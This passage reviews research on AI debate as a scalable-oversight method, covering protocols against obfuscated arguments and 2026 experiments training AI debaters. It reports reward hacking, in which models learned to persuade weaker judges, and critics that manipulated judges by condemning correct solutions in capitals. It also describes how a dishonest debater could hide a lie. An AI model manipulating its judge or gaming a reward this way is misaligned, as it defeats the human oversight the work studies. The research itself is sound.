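Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other AI safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in the comments. The mathematics impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original concern was how to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated won't be fooled, but will also reject many true conclusions. She thinks the protocol likewise rejects any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof whose steps must all be correct, and that it doesn't solve her original examples.

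For a safety verdict, this means the protocol protects against false passes but may produce false alarms. A developer with a sound but unstable argument that a system is safe could lose the debate. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works on debate, objected that the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, because it shows that obfuscation need not let a dishonest debater win. Barnes answered that she had never claimed otherwise.

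The main disagreement is about how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledges that obfuscation may be rare in practice. Her recipe might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment, and he and Brown-Cohen say their paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

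They acknowledge other limits too. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can still fail on a particular one. It also assumes that both sides have similar knowledge and abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator. If human judges have a consistent bias, such as optimism about new safety methods, the final rulings will share it.

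*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes one of these limits with a simpler protocol. The challenger can object that the defender's split is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is right, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one. The challenger needs to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

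Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender has wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a false example about a quarter of the time. If the defender had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one false example would remove the majority, and the challenger could object that the split is too sensitive. If all 99 papers had to support the claim, a random check might find the one that doesn't in only one of 99 debates.

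The difference grows quickly with the number of levels. If the challenger has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at each split, its chance of doing so at all four levels is one in 256, and it would take about 770 repetitions to catch a false conclusion 95 per cent of the time. If each split produces 99 subclaims that must all be true, the chance over four levels can be as low as one in 96 million.

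This protocol's guarantees hold for each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But the protocol covers the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking the judge questions. This result supports Barnes's view that long arguments whose steps must all hold are the hard case. It doesn't affect the ten paracetamol questions, because a judge can answer all ten.

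### Experiments with AI debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI models on prover-estimator debate, including the step of splitting a claim into subclaims. The prover had to defend an answer to a multiple-choice question about a passage, often several thousand words long. The estimator, which also had the passage, gave probabilities for the subclaims, and a stronger model judged the last subclaim.

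The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50 per cent.

Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not just a lack of scale. Their evidence is weak. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, and the largest model had 8 billion, which is small by current standards. Experiments with a prover that can't write relevant subclaims can't show whether the incentives would work for one that can. The debates were also shallow, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation.

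The other recent experiments let a critic attack a whole answer without splitting it into subclaims level by level, but they still provide evidence about whether a critic can find flaws and whether the judge will listen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of accepting them without checking. This fits the requirement that the opponent be able to find the flaw. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on the same project, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing later rounds changed little.

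*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the weaker model, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic.

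The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that even then the critic wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They worry that the limit may also stop it from explaining subtle mistakes, and an obfuscated argument might need such an explanation.

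Wells and colleagues found a similar problem in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026). Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing that it was correct. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions (false alarms), even though the solutions kept improving. More rounds of debate may help against some kinds of manipulation. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports that deeper debates made the judge harder to exploit, but that optimising the critic as well as the model proposing answers added little.

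None of these experiments directly tests whether AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments or whether a new protocol would stop them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among its key assumptions. Irving said the same year that experiments since the original human debates had been too weak to detect the problem.

Guan and Hou suggest that, once the training works, researchers test deep trees with hidden flaws and subclaims that are much harder to check than to state. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained human judges to measure whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, because beating a baseline by a few points would not be enough. Pfau proposes a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present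 a different, correct proof, so checking each step for errors would not expose the lie. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.
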